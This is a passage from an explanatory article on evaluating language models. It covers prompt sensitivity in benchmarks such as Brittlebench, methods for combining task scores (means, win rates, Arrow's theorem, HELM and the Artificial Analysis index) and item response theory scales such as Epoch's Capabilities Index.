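| Average of the four | | 2.58 | 5.13 | 3.6 to 11.5 |

These are the largest drops in each group, so a typical change does less harm.

*Brittlebench* then asks how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the items and how much from the prompts. Each mark is 0 or 1. If p is the share of prompts under which the model answers an item correctly, then

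total variance = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p)

The last term, the prompt part, is zero for an item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for an item it gets right half the time. Suppose a model answers four items correctly under 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of the prompts.

- The average mark is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234.
- Only the third item changes with the prompt. Its p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the average over the four items is 0.0625.
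- The item part is the remainder, 0.172.

The prompt share is 0.0625/0.234, or 27%. *Brittlebench* reports shares of roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

Prompts can account for a large share of the variance and still have little effect on the score. If a model always gets 96 of 100 items right and gets each of the other four right under half the prompts, the total variance is only 0.0196, of which the prompt part is 0.01, or 51%. Yet the model scores between 96% and 100% under every prompt. Guessing also raises the share. If a model guessed afresh among four options every time, every item would have the same expected success rate, and all the variance would count as the prompt part. On MMLU and GPQA, over half the variance came from prompts. *Brittlebench* attributes this to saturation, but for the weaker models on GPQA, guessing is at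 least as likely an explanation.

The split also explains how Hua and colleagues could find steady scores while *Brittlebench* found large prompt shares. If 1,000 items have the same mixture as the four above, and the unstable ones change independently of one another, the standard deviation of the score across prompts is √(0.0625/1000), or about 0.8 percentage points, although the prompt share is still 27%. Scores change a lot only when a prompt helps or harms many items together.

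Rankings changed in 63% of cases when *Brittlebench* made a single change to the prompt. This figure covers only the six open models and counts any change of order, even a swap of two neighbours, which leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. When prompts included no solved examples, the average correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with new lines. Only the padding figure suggests that large changes were frequent.

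### How much of this is misreading?

*Brittlebench* tells the model to put an answer letter inside a tag, and its scoring program reads only that tag, so a correct answer outside it scores zero. This rule probably explains some of the largest drops in score. With solved examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, although guessing would give 20% to 25%. A model that always put a letter inside the tag would be unlikely to do so badly across six benchmarks.

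*Brittlebench* gives Qwen3 32B 65.1% on GSM8K with the original prompts and 20.5% with padding. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.2% for the same model on a subset of GSM8K in its original wording. The subset and settings differ, but the gap between 65.1% and 94.2% is large enough to suggest that the *Brittlebench* set-up was failing to recognise correct answers, or cutting them off, even with the original prompts.

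Scoring programs that misread answers cannot account for all prompt sensitivity. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, *Brittlebench* excluded questions for which its program could not find an answer. Typos, missing small words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, or by 2.38 points when the model reasoned step by step. On HumanEval, a programming test, models copied split words into their code, which then failed to run and should not pass under any scoring rule. Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Better scoring also would not remove a preference for the first answer option, which may explain the widest range in *DOVE*.

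However, these changes are harsher than most users' mistakes. The default typo setting affects about half the words, and the extra-space setting inserts up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Milder noise would presumably have a smaller effect. The effect also depends on the test. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typos steadily lowered small open models' scores on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA.

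Paraphrases come closest to the changes that Hua and colleagues made, and on these the two studies mostly agree. The worst kind of paraphrase lowered the scores of seven of the eight models in *Brittlebench* by 1.2 points or less. GPT-5 lost 5.66 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 12.35, and the model had little opportunity to reason. The swings that Mizrahi and colleagues found with exact matching are therefore a poor predictor of how much rewording changes a recent model's score when the scoring method is good.

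### Different wordings or repeated runs

*Brittlebench* runs each prompt once, so the variation it attributes to prompts includes any that would have appeared without a change of wording. That share is therefore an upper bound on the effect of wording. To separate this effect from run-to-run variation, an evaluator has to repeat the same prompt several times and compare the results with those for different prompts.

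In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on samples from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and collecting five answers to each wording. They checked mathematical answers by value and used several LLM judges for open questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated answers to one wording. Inconsistent judges would raise both figures, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

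The repeated runs also suggest how loose the upper bound might be. When the team ran four models twice on GSM8K at temperature zero, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the marks changed. Noise of that size would inflate the prompt part but wouldn't account for most of it, at least on this test.

In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the typical model got 55% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. The figure was 37% for MMLU and 6% for SimpleQA, where most models got nearly every question wrong. Yet ranking the models by their average scores over all wordings gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores on the original wording, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.99.

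Comparisons between models with similar scores are less reliable. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly identical average scores on MMLU over all the wordings. Llama 3 leads by 10.0 points if a model must succeed on every one of five wordings, but trails by 9.3 if one success is enough. A company whose software can check answers and try again would prefer Llama 3.1, while one that has to rely on the first answer, however the question is worded, would prefer Llama 3.

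In *Same Question, Different Answers*, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on GSM8K when the team averaged over wordings. Human annotators disagreed with the paraphrase-checking program in 2% to 8% of cases, depending on the dataset, so faulty paraphrases could explain part of such a uniform drop. In a later study with stricter checks, the team found an average loss of about two points in its comparisons of smaller and larger models. The models in the two studies only partly overlap, so stricter checking may not fully explain the smaller loss.

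### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the accuracy tests above is GPT-5.4-Mini. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that frontier models are fairly steady, although neither measures benchmark accuracy:

- *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked 20 factual questions in a neutral form and with two irrelevant framings, and collected 20 answers to each version. Every frontier model gave a single consistent answer on at least 17 of the questions, whether or not that answer was correct.
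- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas about what to protect first and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

A model that is steady on average across wordings can still fail on wordings chosen to cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates paraphrases meant to expose factual errors. Of the SimpleQuestions items (short factual questions) that GPT-5 first answered correctly, it got about 10% wrong after one paraphrase and about 25% wrong under at least one of five. These rates leave out questions that GPT-5 first got wrong but might have answered correctly when paraphrased, so they do not show how far its overall accuracy would fall.

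## Combining task scores into one number or ranking

A suite with ten datasets gives each model ten scores, and usually no model is best on all of them. Most publishers therefore add an aggregate score, one number that summarises a model's results on several datasets. Two ways of calculating it can rank models differently, even when both use the same scores.

Suppose model A scores 90 in reading, 50 in law and 20 in physics, while model B scores 70, 60 and 24. The table applies six common rules to these scores. In the table, s₁ to sₙ are a model's scores on n datasets.

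| Rule | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Mean z-score | (s − average of all models) / standard deviation of all models, averaged over datasets | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean win rate | Share of other models beaten on a dataset, averaged over datasets | 0.33 | 0.67 |
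| Borda count | Number of models beaten on a dataset, added up over datasets | 1 | 2 |

A leads on the arithmetic mean and B leads on the other five.

### What the averages assume

The arithmetic mean counts a point equally on every dataset, so A's 20-point lead in reading outweighs B's leads of 10 points in law and 4 in physics. Equal weighting is reasonable if every score is a percentage of similar questions. It is harder to defend when points are much easier to gain on one dataset than on another, because developers then get most of their credit for progress on the easier one.

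The geometric mean ranks models by the ratios between their scores. B's score is 22% lower than A's in reading but 20% higher in both law and physics, and 0.78 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.12, so B ranks higher. Multiplying every model's physics score by the same number would not change the order, which is useful when datasets have different scales. But the order can depend on whether the scores count successes or failures. A's error rates are 10, 50 and 80, with a geometric mean of 34.2, and B's are 30, 40 and 76, with a geometric mean of 45.0. Lower error is better, so A now ranks higher. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way, because the mean error is 100 minus the mean score.

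The harmonic mean depends mostly on a model's lowest scores. Five more points in physics would raise A's harmonic mean from 37.0 to 42.2, past B's, while ten more points in reading would raise it only to 37.5. BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses a harmonic mean over its tasks, so a model cannot make up for failing at one kind of reasoning by excelling at another. However, a few lucky answers on the hardest dataset can decide the ranking.

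Geometric and harmonic means also need a special rule for zeros. A model that scores 90, 90 and 0 on three tasks has a geometric mean of 0, so it ranks below a model that scores 1 on all three.

A chance-corrected mean adjusts each score for guessing before averaging. If s is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing, the corrected score is 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c), so guessing gives 0 and a perfect result still gives 100. If the reading test is true-or-false and the other two tests are open-ended, A's reading score becomes 80 and B's becomes 40, and A's lead on the mean grows from 2 points to 8.7. If the law test is the true-or-false one instead, A's law score falls to 0 and B's to 20, and B leads by 38.0 to 36.7. The correction doubles the weight of each raw point on a true-or-false test because it stretches the 50 points above the guessing score over a range of 100.

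When datasets differ in size, an evaluator must also choose whether to average over items or over datasets. If the reading test has 100 items, the law test 500 and the physics test 400, A answers 42.0% of all items correctly and B 46.6%. The mean over items estimates how often a model would succeed on a question drawn at random from the whole pool, while the mean over datasets gives reading, law and physics equal weight regardless of test size. MMLU has two published averaging standards, one by question and one by subject.

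A weighted index lets the publisher set the importance of each dataset directly. It equals w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where each s is a dataset's score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.2 for reading and 0.4 each for law and physics, B leads 47.6 to 46.0.

### Scores that depend on the other models

A z-score shows how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the average model on a dataset. It puts datasets with different units on one scale, so an evaluator can average accuracy with a rating out of ten, for example. But it also exaggerates small differences. If all the models score between 95 and 96 on a dataset, a gap of half a point can count as much as a gap of 20 points on another dataset.

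Mean win rate and the Borda count use only the order of the models on each dataset. When every model has a score on every dataset, they always produce the same ranking, because mean win rate is the Borda count divided by the largest possible count.

All three rules depend on which other models take part. The table adds two models to the example.

| Model | Reading | Law | Physics | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
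|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 10 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 75 | 30 | 5 | – | 0.11 |

A now leads B by 0.78 to 0.67, though neither model's scores changed. The ranking by average z-score also reverses, with A ahead by 0.89 to 0.46.

Adding C and D raises A's win rate relative to B's because both land between A and B in reading, which widens A's lead there from one place to three. In law and physics they land below both, so B's lead stays at one place in each. A rule that counts places measures the gap between two models by how many other models fall between them. A company could exploit this by releasing weaker versions of its own model. A's developer, for example, would benefit from releasing C and D.

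A win rate is also meaningless without the list of models compared. Latent-ability scales, which estimate a single underlying ability from a model's pattern of results, have a similar limitation, as Epoch AI acknowledges for its Capabilities Index.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of a certain kind must have some such flaw. Arrow's theorem is about voters who rank the same candidates and a rule that combines their rankings into one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to evaluation suites, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three models and two datasets, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

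- It accepts every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It always returns a complete ranking that does not contradict itself (social ordering).
- If one model beats another on every dataset, it also ranks higher overall (weak Pareto).
- No single dataset settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the others (non-dictatorship).
- The final order of two models depends only on how each dataset orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

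Mean win rate and the Borda count meet the first four conditions, so they must fail the fifth. Strictly, Arrow's fifth condition applies to a fixed list of models whose positions change. Suppose all four models are in the ranking from the start, but C and D score 60 and 55 in reading. B then leads A by eight Borda points to seven. If the reading scores of C and D rise to 80 and 75, B drops to six points and A takes the lead with the same seven. The more familiar version of this problem on leaderboards is that a new entry changes the order of existing ones.

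Arrow's theorem does not cover the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, because they use the sizes of the scores. With any of the three, other models' scores cannot affect the order of A and B. The arithmetic mean achieves this by assuming that scores on different datasets are comparable. If the physics test gave three marks for each correct answer instead of one, A's scores would add up to 200 and B's to 202, and B would lead. Z-scores remove this dependence on units but make the order depend on other models again.

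Zhang and Hardt hold that Arrow's theorem applies directly to suites such as HELM that rank models by win rate. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Arrow* that a particular suite produces only some of the possible combinations of rankings, so the condition of universal domain does not hold. The theorem therefore cannot prove that a given leaderboard will violate the theorem's other conditions, but it does show that no rule based only on rankings is guaranteed to meet them before the results are known.

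The problem occurs in published results. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 models with the highest accuracy on MMLU's world history questions in HELM and ranked them by their average position on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus was third. When they added Llama 2, which came last overall, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

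### Majority votes and other voting rules

Another method, pairwise majority, uses the rankings to compare models two at a time and places one above the other if it wins on more datasets. B beats A in law and physics, and beats C and D on two of the three datasets. A beats C and D on all three, and C beats D on all three. The resulting order is B, A, C, D. Adding C and D cannot reverse the order of A and B, because each comparison involves only two models.

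Pairwise majority therefore meets the condition that win rates fail, but it can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give an example of such a circle from the formal logic questions in HELM's MMLU results, this time with metrics as the voters.

| Model | Accuracy | Response time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
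| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and answer length. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons.

Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that circles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that a sensible evaluator would often run into them. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 partly because its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter. That difference counts as much as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy, though few users would weigh the two equally.

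One condition that rules out circles is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter's ranking has one peak and falls steadily on either side of it. The example with four models meets this condition on the line B, A, C, D. The ranking for reading peaks at A, and the rankings for law and physics peak at B.

Gordienko and colleagues checked HELM's MMLU results for 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, about 41%, the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects. They propose that a suite's builders can check for single-peaked rankings before using pairwise majority. Two other structures they study, group-separable and distance-restricted rankings, also give well-behaved results.

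Other proposals from voting theory always return a ranking, even when pairwise majorities form a circle. A Kemeny consensus is the ranking that disagrees least with the datasets, with one disagreement for each pair of models that a dataset puts in the opposite order. For the four models, the ranking B, A, C, D has three disagreements, all with reading, where B comes last. The ranking A, B, C, D has four, so Kemeny's rule places B first, as pairwise majority does. The computation needed for an exact search grows quickly with the number of models, because 20 models have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

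Zhang and Hardt describe a 2022 proposal by Colombo and colleagues to combine NLP benchmarks with a method based on Kemeny's rule, so that datasets with different scales could count equally. Vote'n'Rank, by Rofin and colleagues, offers eight procedures for combining the rankings from each task. The choice may help users find a rule that suits their purpose, but it also lets developers look for the one that favours their own model. Arrow's theorem applies to all of these methods, and Kemeny's rule can still reverse the order of two models when a new entry creates a cycle of pairwise wins.

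All these methods also discard the size of each win. B's four-point lead in physics counts as much as A's 20-point lead in reading. This makes sense if the two scales are not comparable, but it loses useful information if they are.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how much the model rankings in existing suites depend on such choices. They tested seven suites that average scores and 11 rankings that use win rates, including some for image models.

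They measured diversity as 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between the rankings on different tasks. Diversity is 0 if the models rank the same on every task, and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. They also measured sensitivity, which is how far the final ranking can move after a change that they think should not affect it.

For the suites that average scores, the change was to replace some of the correct answers in a dataset with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's score s on that dataset becomes

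αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score expected on the random answers. Since p is the same for every model, it cannot affect the order, and the change amounts to giving the dataset a weight of α. Zhang and Hardt searched for the weights that would change the ranking most. They report the share of model pairs that swapped order and the largest move by any model, as a share of the largest move possible.

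| Suite | Number of models | Diversity | Pairs that swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

On GLUE, one model moved about 62 places in the ranking, a move of 72%. Across the suites that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped order and at 0.77 with the largest move.

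Some relationship between dataset disagreement and reversals is inevitable, because if one model beats another on every dataset, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. The study estimates how large the effect can be, and the estimate depends on how extreme the weights are. The search could cut a dataset's weight to 1% of another's or less, which nearly deletes it, and many users would consider that a relevant change. Publishers often choose weights by default, but the choice still had a large effect when every dataset kept at least half its weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 13% of model pairs then swapped order and one model moved about 45 places.

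Zhang and Hardt probably overstate the leaderboard's diversity, because they used only its top 100 models out of thousands. Models chosen for their high averages tend to have similar averages, so a model that is stronger on one task has to be weaker on another.

For rankings by win rate, Zhang and Hardt started with the top fifth of the models and searched for the subset of the remaining models that would most disrupt the order. More than half of the 11 rankings had a largest move of at least 50%. The top fifth contains 13 models in the HELM accuracy ranking but only about five in the seven rankings of image models, where a 50% move is only two places. The correlation with diversity was also weaker, at 0.61 for swapped pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. Zhang and Hardt think this may be partly because they had to estimate missing scores. These worst cases do not show how often an ordinary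 new release reorders the top models.

### HELM's two rules

HELM has used both simple averages and win rates. The original suite and its smaller 2023 successor, HELM Lite, ranked models by mean win rate. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain that a simple average is easy to understand, but that averaging different metrics, which in their suite included exact matching, word overlap and a translation metric, is "dubious semantically". They concede that a win rate depends on which models are compared.

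Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM, switched from win rates to mean scores in March 2025 with a new suite, HELM Capabilities. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), it did so because win rates depend on the set of models compared and tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. One of the suite's five scenarios, a test of conversation, is rated from 1 to 10. CRFM converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging, so 5.5 becomes 0.5.

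Gemini 2.0 Flash came first among the 22 models, with a mean of 0.679, although other models had the best scores on four of the five scenarios. Its lead came mostly from a test of Olympiad-level mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose mean was 0.674, scored highest on the tests of general knowledge and scientific reasoning.

A later HELM leaderboard for tasks with very long inputs shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Stanford CRFM published results for 11 models on five tasks, and the table lists the five models with the highest mean scores. The win rates are calculated from the published scores of all 11 models, with a tie counted as half a win.

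| Model | Question, one passage | Question, several passages | Question on a novel | Summary of a novel | Repeated requests | Mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
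| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate. GPT-4.1 mini ranks second by mean score and fifth by win rate, and Llama 4 Maverick is the reverse. The geometric mean puts Palmyra X5 second, by a margin of about 0.001. Each task has only 100 items, so these four models may be equally good.

The results also illustrate CRFM's complaint about small differences. On the test of repeated requests, in which a model has to find one of several similar passages in a long conversation, Maverick scored 0.215 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, which counts as a full win for Maverick.

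The mean has the opposite problem. All five tasks officially have equal weight, but the summaries hardly affect the result because their scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary, range only from 0.110 to 0.176 across the 11 models. The gap between the best and worst summary scores therefore changes the mean by only 0.013, compared with 0.070 for questions that draw on several passages. Llama 4 Scout had the best summary score but came eighth overall. Without win rates, a model's score no longer depended on the other models, but the mean brought back the mixture of metrics that *HELM Lite* had tried to avoid.

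Stanford CRFM kept the new rule of ranking models by mean score in *HELM Arabic* (2025). HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### The weights of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the total weight and divides it unequally among that category's evaluations.

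| Category | Evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to open-source software) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks on a command line) | 15% |
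| | CritPt, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond (hard questions in many fields) | 10% |

These weights are very different from those of a mean over items. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions. Solving one more CritPt problem adds a quarter of a point to an index out of 100, as much as the accuracy component adds for 75 more correct answers on AA-Omniscience. The component for avoiding hallucination also rewards something other than ability, since a model that declined every question would have no hallucinations and could get all five points.

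The evaluations have different scoring rules as well. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective completed, but no credit if the model breaks one of the task's safety rules. GDP.pdf gives credit only for answers that satisfy every criterion, so ten points on one are not equivalent to ten points on the other.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, a number estimated from head-to-head comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score with the formula

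(Elo − 500) / 2000

and limits the result to a fixed range. The reference model, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, has a rating of 1000, so it scores 0.25 on this component and gains 3.75 index points from it. A further 100 Elo points would be worth 0.75 index points.

Elo ratings can change as new models arrive, for the same reason that win rates can. Artificial Analysis keeps old totals from changing by freezing each model's rating when the model joins the index. However, models that joined at different times were therefore rated against different opponents.

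The totals also can't be compared between versions of the index. A third-party copy of the version 4.0 ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lists May 2026 scores of 61 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60 for GPT-5.5, both at their highest settings. Under version 4.1, in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 56 and 55. The new version lowered both scores by five points and left the one-point gap unchanged.

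### Whether to publish one number

The original HELM paper partly argues against relying on one number. Liang and colleagues wrote that useful systems reflect many values besides accuracy. Combining HELM's separate measurements of these values into one score would require deciding, for example, how many points of accuracy make up for one more toxic answer in a hundred. No test can determine that number, because it depends on what the model is for.

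Even an index that measures only ability can hide large differences in how well a model does on different kinds of task. In AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but it scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A company that needs help with office documents or physics would learn little from the total.

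The usual defense of publishing a single number is that users will make one anyway. Someone who has to choose one model must combine the results somehow, even if only by counting wins in a table. If the publisher provides no aggregate, many readers will take a plain mean of whatever columns they see, which is also a choice of weights and probably a worse one. HELM published a mean win rate despite its emphasis on many values. Artificial Analysis says it is confident that its index is a more useful comparison of models than any other metric, though it warns that the index may not suit every use. Its methodology page does not support the claim with a test of how well the index predicts which model users find most helpful in their own work.

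There is a good case for publishing a documented aggregate, but users with different needs will want different ones. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for several professions, each weighted by how often an ability appears in real tasks in that field. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to office projects carried out by agents and 25% to business knowledge. These weights are easier to defend than general-purpose ones because accountants can check them against their own work.

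A publisher can also report how much a ranking depends on the weights. In the example of A and B, suppose law and physics have equal weights and reading has weight w. A's lead is then 20w − 7(1 − w), which is positive when w is more than 7/27. The publisher could tell readers that A ranks above B only if they give reading more than about 26% of the weight.

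## Comparing models that took different tests

A mean or a win rate compares models fairly only if every model has a score on every dataset, which is almost never true over several years. Few people run a model from 2021 on the benchmarks of 2026, where it would score close to zero. There is also little reason to run current models on the many 2021 benchmarks where they would get nearly everything right.

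Suppose an older model, P, scored 75% on an old benchmark and never took the new one. A newer model, Q, scored 90% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. P has the higher average, 75% to 70%, even though Q beat P on the only benchmark they share. A fair comparison must account for how hard each benchmark is.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory (IRT) estimates difficulty and ability together. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that link an unobservable trait, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. A common version gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly as

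P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the item's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. The chance falls to 27% at one unit below and 12% at two units below.

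The same formula can describe a whole benchmark, with the model's score in place of the chance of a correct answer. The slope then reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, the benchmark works over a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

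Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale. WeirdML contains unusual machine-learning tasks and ARC-AGI contains abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

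### Predicting a missing score

The formula is easiest to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D), so if two benchmarks have the same slope α, the ratio of two models' odds is the same on both.

On the old benchmark, Q scored 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and P scored 75%, or 3 to 1, so Q's odds are three times P's. On the new benchmark, Q scored 50%, or 1 to 1, so P's odds there should be 1 to 3, which is a predicted score of 25%. P would then average 50% over the two benchmarks, well below Q's 70%.

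This assumes equal slopes, and three scores are too few to check that. Suppose a third model, R, took both benchmarks and scored 80% on the old one and 40% on the new one. R's odds were then 4/9 of Q's on the old benchmark and 2/3 of Q's on the new one. Since 2/3 is the square root of 4/9, the new benchmark has half the slope of the old one. P's odds on the new benchmark should then be the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58, so its predicted score is 37% instead of 25%.

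Prediction requires at least one model that took both benchmarks, because otherwise their difficulties could not be put on the same scale. In real data, hundreds of scores imply slightly different values for each ability, difficulty and slope, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the scores together.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions the same. The scores therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, and the analyst has to fix both by choosing anchors.

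Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI sets the scale of its Capabilities Index (ECI) by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65 on the first scale, a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 25% more capable than one at 120.

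### The Rosetta Stone paper

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They used whole-benchmark scores because item-level results are often unavailable. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and the rest came from outside sources, whose settings vary. When a model had results from several settings, they kept the highest. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

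The fitting program minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme parameter values. Without the penalty, the estimated difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scored zero could be infinite. To get error bars, Ho and colleagues changed one ability or difficulty at a time until the fit became 5% worse. These bars show how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but they are not confidence intervals, because the 5% does not correspond to any probability.

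They checked the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. However, the program estimated the parameters from these same scores, so the figures probably overstate how well it would predict new ones.

The paper's main test on held-out models concerns a different quantity, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The research organisation METR estimates it mostly from software tasks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks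 with enough data. This suggests that the common scale contains information that most single benchmarks lack, at least about software work.

The formula's errors also form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single ability score per model cannot represent such specialisation. They chose it to see whether the simplest version would be useful.

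The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Also, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make the same questions count about twice as much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index applies the same formula to a collection of results that Epoch AI keeps updating. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index includes saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU so that the scale covers older models too.

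In November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new fit starts with every ability and difficulty from −50 to 50 equally plausible, on a raw scale, and uses the benchmark scores to narrow these ranges. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation of the actual score is

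2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

With a noise level of 0.10, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%.

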